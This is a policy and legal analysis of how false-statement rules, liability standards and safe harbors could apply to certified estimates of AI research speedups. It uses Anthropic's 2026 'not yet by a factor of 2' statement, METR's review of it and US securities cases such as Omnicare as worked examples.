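# Certifying uncertain estimates: false-statement rules, safe harbors and reported AI research speedups

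## What a person certifies when the number is an estimate

A certification is a signed statement by a named person that a report is accurate, to some stated standard. Company executives certify accounts and doctors certify diagnoses, and the law penalizes false certifications so that a specific person has a reason to check. Proposals in the United States would require companies that train the most advanced AI models to tell the government how much those models help build their successors, and developers may soon have to certify what they report. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could bring new capabilities faster than regulators can write rules for them.

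Suppose such a law passes, and an officer of one of these companies is asked to sign a form certifying that AI made the company's research 1.9 times faster last quarter. That figure is an *AI research multiplier*, which is how many times faster the developer's AI capabilities improve with AI's help than they would without it. A few analysts estimated it from a staff survey and some assumptions. Nobody measured it, and equally competent analysts might have arrived at 1.6 or 2.3. If the officer signs and the figure is wrong, the law has to specify whether the officer has made a false statement.

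The form is invented, but most of its parts have been proposed. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for quarterly filings on the automation of AI research, penalties for "knowingly false statements" and protection for developers who correct their own errors in good faith. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but no officer would have to certify the quarterly filings. An earlier proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also called for a named corporate officer, plus a separate confirmation that the company had put its safety framework into practice.

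The estimate could have significant consequences. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing body hold companies to bounds on how fast capabilities grow. One company's figure is already in dispute. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

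### Fact, estimate and forecast

Some numbers about AI in research are measurements. Anyone who applies the same counting rule to the same records gets the same answer, so a mistake is easy to show. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that daily lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 were eight times an earlier level.

The AI research multiplier is different, because half of the comparison never took place. To know it, one would need to see the research that the company would have done in the same three months with its AI tools switched off. It is an estimate of a present quantity that nobody can observe directly. (Last quarter counts as "present" here, since the thing in question has already happened.)

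An experiment could supply the missing half by letting developers use AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. METR (2026) tried this and reported that developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Those are the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out lowers the measured speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also noted that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

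Asking people is easier, but their answers depend on the question. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated gains in the speed of work from gains in its value. METR considers value closer to a multiplier on a person's contribution to AI research, but it is harder for respondents to think about. Reported speed gains are probably too high, partly because people use AI for quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

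A forecast is a claim about something that hasn't happened yet, such as "our next model will be out by June". Lawyers call it a *forward-looking statement*, a term that covers projections, plans and expectations about the future, and the assumptions behind them. Forecasts are in one respect easier to judge than estimates, because everyone can see in June whether the model is out, but nobody can ever observe how last quarter's research would have gone without AI.

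A person could also certify the wrong quantity. *Labor uplift* is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI, and it is normally much larger than the AI research multiplier. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent put labor uplift at about 4. Around the same time, the company described its overall research speedup as "well short of" 2. Both figures can be right, as METR (2026) pointed out, because research depends on computing power as well as labor, and AI assistance multiplies only the labor. In the same note, METR guessed that the overall speedup would reach 2 when labor uplift reached roughly 3.5.

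*Observed acceleration* is the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate. More chips or better luck would raise it, as would AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

To see where the officer's 1.9 might come from, take a toy formula. Hold computing power fixed, and suppose that research speed grows with labor raised to the power 0.55, so that doubling everyone's output makes research about 46% faster. (An exponent of 0.55 roughly reproduces METR's guess, since 3.5 to that power is about 2.) If the staff survey gives a labor uplift of 3.2, then

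AI research multiplier = 3.2^0.55 ≈ 1.9.

But nobody knows the exponent to two decimal places. With 0.5 the result is 1.8, and with 0.6 it is 2.0. An analyst could defend any of these exponents, and if a legal duty begins at 2, the choice determines whether the company has it.

### Four ways an estimate can be wrong

Say that the officer signs for 1.9 and that the figure turns out to be wrong. Several quite different things may have happened.

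There may have been a *data error*, with someone typing 3.2 into the spreadsheet when the survey had produced 2.3. The company's own method, correctly applied, would have given about 1.6.

The 1.9 could also have been a *disbelieved figure*, if the analysts' best estimate was 2.1 and management wrote 1.9 on the form because reaching 2 would have triggered an obligation.

Or the company used a *baseless method*, such as informally asking six enthusiasts or presenting growth in lines of code as growth in research speed. A baseless method can be hard to distinguish from a weak one. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. That is severe criticism, but it doesn't show that the survey had no reasonable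 basis. People rely on weak evidence when they have nothing better, and a court would have to decide when evidence is too weak to provide a reasonable basis.

The last possibility is an *honest miss*, in which the company chose a sound method, applied it properly and believed the result, but the result was wrong. Sincere people can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI but thought it had sped them up (recounted in Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). A company relying on such reports would have certified a gain when there was a loss. Once a result like that is widely known, it is harder to call uncorrected self-reports a sound method, so what was an honest miss can become a baseless method within a couple of years.

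Only the figure that the company reported but did not believe is plainly a lie. It would still be a lie if 1.9 later proved closer to the truth than 2.1. The other errors range from sloppiness to bad luck.

### The ladder of mental states

The law sorts these cases mainly by *mens rea*, the state of mind required for liability. Under *strict liability*, a false statement is enough, even if the speaker believed it and was careful. *Negligence* means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would. *Recklessness* means making a statement despite a known or obvious risk that it is false. *Deliberate ignorance* means avoiding facts that one suspects would show the statement to be false. *Actual knowledge* means knowing, when making the statement, that it is false or misleading.

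The table shows which errors are punishable under each standard, assuming that the form states the multiplier without qualification, the multiplier is wrong, and the officer knew what the company believed.

| Standard | Data error | Disbelieved figure | Baseless method | Honest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | If a reasonable check would have caught it | Yes | Yes | No |
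| Recklessness | If the officer ignored a known or obvious risk of error | Yes | If the officer ignored a known or obvious lack of basis | No |
| Deliberate ignorance | If the officer suspected it and avoided checking | Yes | If the officer suspected it and avoided a review | No |
| Actual knowledge | If the officer knew | Yes | If the officer knew the figure had no basis | No |

Much depends on the assumption about the officer. In a large company, the person who signs is rarely the person who estimates, and an officer can sincerely sign a figure that every analyst thinks is too low. Under an actual-knowledge rule, that officer isn't liable. The rule also gives officers some reason to avoid the analysts, which is the behavior that a deliberate-ignorance standard is meant to catch. So a statute that forbids "knowingly" false statements needs to specify which states of mind short of actual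 knowledge, if any, the word covers, and ARI's blueprint leaves that open.

Estimates cause problems at both ends of the ladder. At the bottom, strict liability requires a true value to compare with the reported one. For a count of code lines, the records contain that value. For the AI research multiplier, the enforcer would have only another estimate, so in practice the developer would be liable for disagreeing with the enforcer's preferred method. Full access to the developer's evidence would not solve this problem. METR's staff saw confidential evidence at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of it had several plausible readings and left researchers at both organizations significantly uncertain.

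It is hard to prove that anyone *knew* 1.9 was false if nobody knew the true figure. An investigator can use emails and spreadsheets to prove that the company's own estimate was 2.1. That is evidence of what the company believed, and it makes a case only if the law treats the signed figure as a statement of the company's belief.

### False, misleading and material

A true statement can still be misleading if it leaves a reasonable reader with a wrong impression, for example by omitting something. Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code is an accurate count, and the company published it with a warning that it was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Without that warning, the count could have misled anyone who took it for a measure of productivity. Similarly, "Our estimate is 1.9" on the officer's form may be literally true, but if the analysts gave a range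 of 1.4 to 2.6 and the form leaves it out, the reader will think the company is much more certain than it is.

Under most false-statement rules, it also matters whether the error was *material*, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable reader's decision. That depends on more than the error's size. If a law has a threshold at 2, reporting 1.9 when the right answer was 2.0 could change what a regulator does, while reporting 1.2 when the right answer was 1.3 might not.

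### Safe harbors and the wording of the signature

Lawmakers who want estimates from people afraid of being wrong often add a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects a statement from liability if it meets set conditions. US securities law has one for forward-looking statements, which the lawyers King, Roman and Janvier describe as protection against civil liability for financial and operational projections. A speedup multiplier for last quarter is a claim about the past, so a rule written for projections wouldn't obviously cover it. A *good-faith safe harbor* would fit better, because it would protect an estimate that turned out wrong only if the person certifying it believed it and had a reasonable basis for it.

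Strict liability with a good-faith safe harbor can differ from negligence in who has to prove what, though the two may look alike. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the government has to show that the developer was careless. Under a safe harbor, the developer may instead have to show that it met the conditions, which in practice means keeping a record of the method, the data and any dissent.

The wording of the certification matters as much as the liability rule. If the officer certifies that the figure "is accurate", the natural reading is a promise that it matches the true value, and any of the four errors breaks that promise. The officer's lawyers will answer that an estimate is accurate if it faithfully reports what the analysts concluded. On that reading, an honest estimate that turns out wrong doesn't break the promise, and neither does one produced by faithfully following a baseless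 method. If the drafter doesn't define "accurate", a judge will have to decide which reading applies.

An officer who signs "to the best of my knowledge" certifies a belief. The wording prohibits little beyond certifying a figure that the officer knew was disbelieved. Officers who know less therefore take less risk by signing, so a careful drafter adds something like "after reasonable inquiry".

An officer who certifies that a number is "based on reasonable estimates" vouches for the method used to produce it. A baseless method would make that certification false, and a careless data error probably would too. But a developer with several reasonable methods can pick the one that gives a convenient answer and still certify truthfully. In the toy example, the exponents 0.5 and 0.6 are both reasonable. An officer who believes 0.6 and signs for 0.5 has certified a reasonable estimate but misstated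 the company's view.

A form can close that gap by having the company certify three things together: that the figure is its own best estimate, that the attached method produced it, and that the company has a reasonable basis for that method. An investigator can check each claim against the company's files without having to establish how fast research would have gone without AI. The regulator wanted to know the speed, but the company is promising only that it was candid and careful in estimating it.

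A regulator can also ask for fewer estimates. ARI's blueprint puts auditable measures first, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, and allows developers' own estimates, such as researcher-equivalent hours, only as a supplement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. These measures are easier to certify than estimates. But converting them into a multiplier requires assumptions like the 0.55 above, and a law that limits the pace of AI progress has to refer to that pace somehow.

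If the law requires companies to report the multiplier, it needs a rule for when a wrong estimate counts as a false statement. The rule has to catch a company that reports 1.9 but believes the figure is 2.1. It should not leave a company that measures carefully and gets the number wrong worse off than one that never measured.

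## Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's review of it

The officer with the 1.9 is invented, but Anthropic was in a similar position in August 2026. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The threshold in its own safety policy was also a factor of 2. No law required the statement, and nobody had to certify it. But Anthropic had also written a more detailed private version of the report, and let METR read it along with a lot of internal data.

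### The threshold and the August statement

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July 2026. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.) Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the doubling, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

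The first condition concerns observed acceleration, because it compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. The second concerns the cause. It could mean that AI alone must double the pace, or that the pace must double for whatever mix of reasons, with AI plausibly the main one. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", a statement METR quotes and one that leans toward the first, stricter reading. Anthropic added that the gains were mostly in engineering, and less in judging which research to pursue.

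According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, and that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. That statement is about the AI research multiplier, which compares the present with a world without the AI tools, whereas the policy compares the present with the past. The two comparisons give the same number only if nothing except AI has changed and AI gave no help in the earlier period.

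The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

These statements are consistent with each other and with the public one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Anthropic's beliefs about the multiplier formed a bell curve centered on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The company would then think the multiplier had probably not reached 2, and would put the chance that it had at about 37%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair report of the first belief, but a reader who saw only that public sentence could not have guessed the second.

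METR also calculated, from figures in the private report, that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. By Brinsa's account, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But one indicator isn't an overall estimate, and Anthropic had other evidence to weigh against it.

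In its formal verdict, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. This was close to what Anthropic had written privately, since both thought a doubling was plausible but not certain. They disagreed mostly about how much of that uncertainty the public should have heard.

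### What METR measured

METR published its review on November 5, 2026, together with a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

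The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise an unchanged trend. Adding the internal models makes a lasting change of pace more likely. It also raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release. Outsiders would have had trouble reproducing METR's figure even with a perfect method,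 because they didn't have the data points for the internal models.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. It takes for granted the choice of models and an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is spread out. The second assumption matters because a composite index has to turn "solves 80% of the tasks" and "solves 90%" into positions on a scale. The step from 80% to 90% is small if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder, but large if they are far harder. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of those choices fitted the data about equally well. The problem will probably get worse, since Anthropic's models already solve most of the tasks in these benchmarks.

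METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. Only the first explanation gives much reason to doubt the 1.9.

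Another problem is that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline inflates the ratio. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much, which need not be the average pace since March 2024. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year over METR's baseline period and by 19 afterwards. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio that matters for the policy is 19/12, or about 1.6, rather than 1.9.

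After weighing the index together with non-public evidence, most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks. They said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Some members did not share the majority's conclusion. Everyone agreed that the evidence is strongest for tasks a computer can grade, so it's unclear how far it extends to the messier parts of research.

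### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

These figures include every cause of faster progress, so none of them is an AI research multiplier yet. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

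That 80% is a subjective judgment. METR called it substantially uncertain, Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question, and most of the reasoning is redacted. But one researcher described a mechanism, according to Brinsa. Setting up a test of a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, whereas people now test many more ideas with AI.

Taking METR's guess at face value, the arithmetic is short. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra:

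1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

So counting only AI's share reduces 1.9 to about 1.7. (If the causes multiply rather than add, the result is 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7.) Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. For AI's share alone to double the pace, the observed acceleration would have to be 2.25.

On the strict reading of Anthropic's policy, METR's central numbers put the company below the threshold. On the looser reading, a pace of about 2x is enough if AI is the main cause. Cotra takes the looser reading and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. People who accept all of METR's numbers could still disagree with her because they read the policy differently.

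An adjustment in the other direction raises the estimate. The AI research multiplier includes all of AI's help, and Anthropic's staff already had some during the baseline period. In METR's survey of AI use, respondents estimated in retrospect that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. If that held at Anthropic, and if research speed grows with labor to the power 0.55, as in the officer's formula, AI was already making research about 16% faster before the acceleration began. Multiplying 1.72 by 1.16 gives 2.0, which meets the threshold. This calculation deserves little weight, since it applies one group's recollections to another group's work. But a competent analyst might make the same assumptions, and they are enough to change the result from "not yet by a factor of 2" to "by a factor of 2".

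### From overall progress to labor, and back

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works out how much larger in three steps.

The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power the developer used to train it and how efficiently. Researchers improve only the efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress, so software progress must more than double. Cotra puts the required speedup at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, which fits a developer that got between half and two-thirds of its earlier progress from software. With an even split, for example, software goes from contributing one unit of progress a year to three while hardware still contributes one, so the total doubles from two to four. Because the size of the speedup and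 AI's part in it are both uncertain, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times.

The second step converts the software speedup into a labor uplift. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of labor when compute is fixed. The labor uplift is therefore the square of the software speedup, so AI would have to multiply researchers' labor by about 4 (2²) to 9 (3²) to double overall progress.

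The third step accounts for diminishing returns. Researchers who move faster use up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement then takes more work than the last. The labor uplift that was enough to double the pace a few months ago is therefore no longer enough. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

Cotra compares a tenfold labor uplift to a researcher who does everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking, and so lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

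Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on researcher uplift, arrived at a much smaller requirement for a doubling, a labor uplift of about 3.5. Most of the gap arises because Kwa asks when *research* goes twice as fast, while Cotra asks when *capabilities* improve twice as fast. Part of the improvement in capabilities comes from training compute that AI assistance does not affect. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labor and compute together produce research progress. If we keep Cotra's first step but replace the square root with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 needs a labor uplift of about 5 to 7.

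The choice matters for anyone who has to turn a staff survey into a multiplier for a form. The table converts three labor figures for Anthropic into overall speedups. The Cotra columns come from running the first two steps backwards. They leave out diminishing returns, and including them would lower the results.

| Labor uplift | Where the figure comes from | Kwa's conversion | Cotra's, if software was half of earlier progress | Cotra's, if software was two-thirds |
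|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Kwa's basic estimate from code output | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Staff poll, March 2026 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The median answer in Anthropic's March poll was 4. Kwa's conversion would have put the company above a factor of 2 in the spring, when it was describing itself as well short of that. Cotra's conversion gives 1.5 to 1.7, which makes the company's description look fair. The officer's survey figure of 3.2 also depends on the conversion, giving 1.9 under the simple formula and 1.4 or 1.5 under Cotra's.

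Diminishing returns also make it harder to compare developers. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress. That may reflect a real difference between it and Anthropic, or a difference in what the two companies measured and which period they used as a baseline. But AI could be contributing to research even if the pace of progress stayed steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, a developer may need more and more help from AI to maintain the same pace. Its observed acceleration would then be 1 while its AI research multiplier was well above 1. So even if both companies' figures are honest, a regulator who used them to rank the companies might misjudge how much AI contributes to each one's research.

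### What code counts and staff surveys can show

All of these conversions need a labor figure to start from, and the available ones are poor.

Counting code is the most objective method. Kwa began with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person, which Anthropic itself said overstates the productivity gain. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. Under a standard economic model, their total output would then be the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times what it was.

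Kwa's answer depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other work, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and they have a lot of time left over. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more hours coding, so the same output implies a smaller gain per hour. The two effects nearly cancel, and the answer stays within about 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions.

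The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of a line of code. AI may write longer code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long, the eightfold rise becomes a rise of 4.4 times, and a version of the model that treats routine and high-stakes code separately gives a labor uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be producing tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and some may code with AI just because they enjoy it. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5, from coding help alone. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

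Surveys cover the whole job, but it is often unclear what question people are answering. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the fourfold figure could mean. On one straightforward interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, at the same quality and without burning out. The post's author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. A respondent who was thinking of the tasks that AI is good at, or of how much more code they now produce, could honestly answer 4 without believing that it was.

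METR's survey of AI use shows how much the estimate depends on what people are asked. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times faster, but the same people put the change in the *value* of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Kwa's conversion turns 3 into an overall speedup of 1.8, and 1.4 into 1.2. METR excluded only 3% of respondents for anomalous answers, and the rest were fairly consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

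The survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had more basic problems. Besides the small sample and coarse questions, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR said it would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it.

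By October 2026 the numbers were much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that it matches surprisingly well the tenfold uplift her reasoning requires. The match gives her reasoning limited support, because her figure could easily have been 5 or 20, and the poll question, which was about the voters' own work, may have had little to do with the quantity in her model.

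The main reason to distrust self-reports is still METR's 2025 trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The tools in that trial are now out of date. METR's February 2026 update found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, according to the forecasting group AI Futures Project. METR thought these numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. We can't infer AI's effect at Anthropic from either trial, because staff there have had more practice and better models. Kwa attributed part of the developers' error in the 2025 trial to inexperience and thought that part would not apply at Anthropic, though the rest might.

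### Anthropic's side of it

The evidence doesn't support the claim that Anthropic knew the answer was 2 and told the public something lower. The company's central estimate was below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It acknowledged in writing that the estimate might be too low, and gave the document to METR, an outside evaluator. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, was free to criticize the document, and did criticize it. Mowshowitz, a critic of the AI companies' plans, gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation at all.

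Outside experts had not expected a twofold speedup either. Mowshowitz says that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, with the release of its Opus 5.5 model, so if anything it was publicly claiming a larger speedup than many informed outsiders believed.

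Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings when the Associated Press asked. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, later agreed with much of what METR found. He wrote that AI was making the company's research faster but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". That seems correct, given the spread of estimates above.

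The redactions are harder to defend. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and details about what might slow further progress. McCandlish conceded that outsiders could check less of METR's work as a result. He argued that the missing details had commercial value and that rival developers could use them to speed up. The second reason goes beyond profit, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and helping rivals speed up would work against that. But without the missing evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR said they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

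METR also disclosed reasons to be careful with its judgment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

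In the week METR published, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra was arguing that it already had.

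## Opinions and risk warnings in a share offering

Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold appeared in a *registration statement*, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. A mistake there can cost a company far more than the same mistake in a voluntary safety report. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue over a false registration statement without proving that anyone lied or was careless.

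Registration statements are full of estimates, which companies would try to leave out if every wrong one led to liability. Courts have made it workable to include them by treating a stated opinion as, roughly, a promise that the company believes it and formed it in the way a reader would expect.

### Who is liable, and for what

Buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. The company has very few defenses. It can show that a buyer already knew the truth or that the share price fell for some other reason, but it is not a defense that the company was honest and careful.

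The company's directors, the executives who sign the document and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) get more protection than the company itself. They can plead *due diligence*, which requires them to prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement on reasonable grounds. This amounts to a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant.

Courts expect directors and underwriters to investigate a company's statements properly. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal court in New York considered a filing in which a bowling-alley builder had overstated its sales and its backlog of orders. The court held one outside director liable even though he had joined the board only a month before the filing took effect and had relied on his colleagues' assurances. The underwriters had asked management sensible questions, but they were liable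 too because they hadn't checked the answers against the company's contracts and minutes.

If the officer's 1.9 figure appeared in a registration statement, the officer could cite a careful review of the analysts' work as a defense, but the company could not. An outside expert could also be liable if the company named the expert as the source of the figure and the expert consented, so an evaluator like METR might hesitate to consent.

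### What an opinion promises

Omnicare was the largest US provider of pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares in 2005, it wrote in the registration statement that it believed its contracts were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11, without claiming that Omnicare's executives had lied. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, reasoning that under strict liability a company can be liable for an opinion simply because it was wrong.

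The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that when a company says "we believe we are obeying the law", it is stating a fact about its own belief. If the company does believe this, the statement is true, even if a judge later finds its contracts illegal. Section 11 makes a company strictly liable for untrue statements of fact, but a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

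But a company can still be liable for an opinion in three ways. The simplest is by stating an opinion it doesn't hold. A company that says "we believe" is claiming to hold the belief, so if it doesn't, it has made a false statement of fact.

An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. Kagan imagined a manufacturer that says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution on the market because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If the manufacturer doesn't use that technology, the statement is false even if it sincerely believes its televisions have the highest resolution.

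Finally, a company can mislead investors by leaving out facts about the basis of its opinion. Kagan's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. This can mislead investors even if the company is sincere and right about the law, because investors who read that sentence in a registration statement will assume that somebody checked. They would also be misled if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew that the federal government disagreed.

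The Court put limits on claims about omitted facts. Investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence, so a company needn't mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. Investors must also consider any hedges and disclaimers around the opinion. A buyer who sues must identify particular facts about what the company knew or failed to look into, which the Court admitted is hard to do. The pension funds alleged one fact that might qualify, which was that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about a heightened legal risk in one of its contracts. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether omitting this warning had made the opinion misleading.

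Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought that people who give an opinion imply only that they themselves consider its basis adequate, and that asking what a reasonable investor would expect invites lawsuits based on hindsight. Suppose a company informally asks six enthusiasts how much AI has helped them and sincerely considers their answers a good enough basis for announcing a multiplier of 1.9. On Scalia's view, the company has done nothing wrong, but under the majority's rule it has misled investors if the announcement led them to expect a proper study.

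Although Section 11 nominally imposes strict liability, a company is not liable for an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong if it presents the figure as its opinion and doesn't misrepresent the basis. Strict liability still applies to the facts given in support. For example, if a company estimates 1.9 "based on a staff survey showing a labor uplift of 3.2", but the survey actually showed 2.3 and someone mistyped it, the company is liable if the error is material, and proving this doesn't require knowing the true multiplier.

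### Estimates that don't look like opinions

Omnicare had written "we believe", but companies often give an estimate as a bare number. In *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), the federal appeals court in New York held that a bare number can still be an opinion. Regions, a bank, carried about $6 billion of goodwill on its books, which was the amount by which the price it paid for a rival exceeded the value of the rival's identifiable assets. It had also set aside reserves for loans it didn't expect borrowers to repay. In April 2008, a Regions subsidiary sold securities to the public using a registration statement that included these figures. In January 2009, the bank wrote off about $6 billion of goodwill and reported that it had sharply increased its provision for bad loans.

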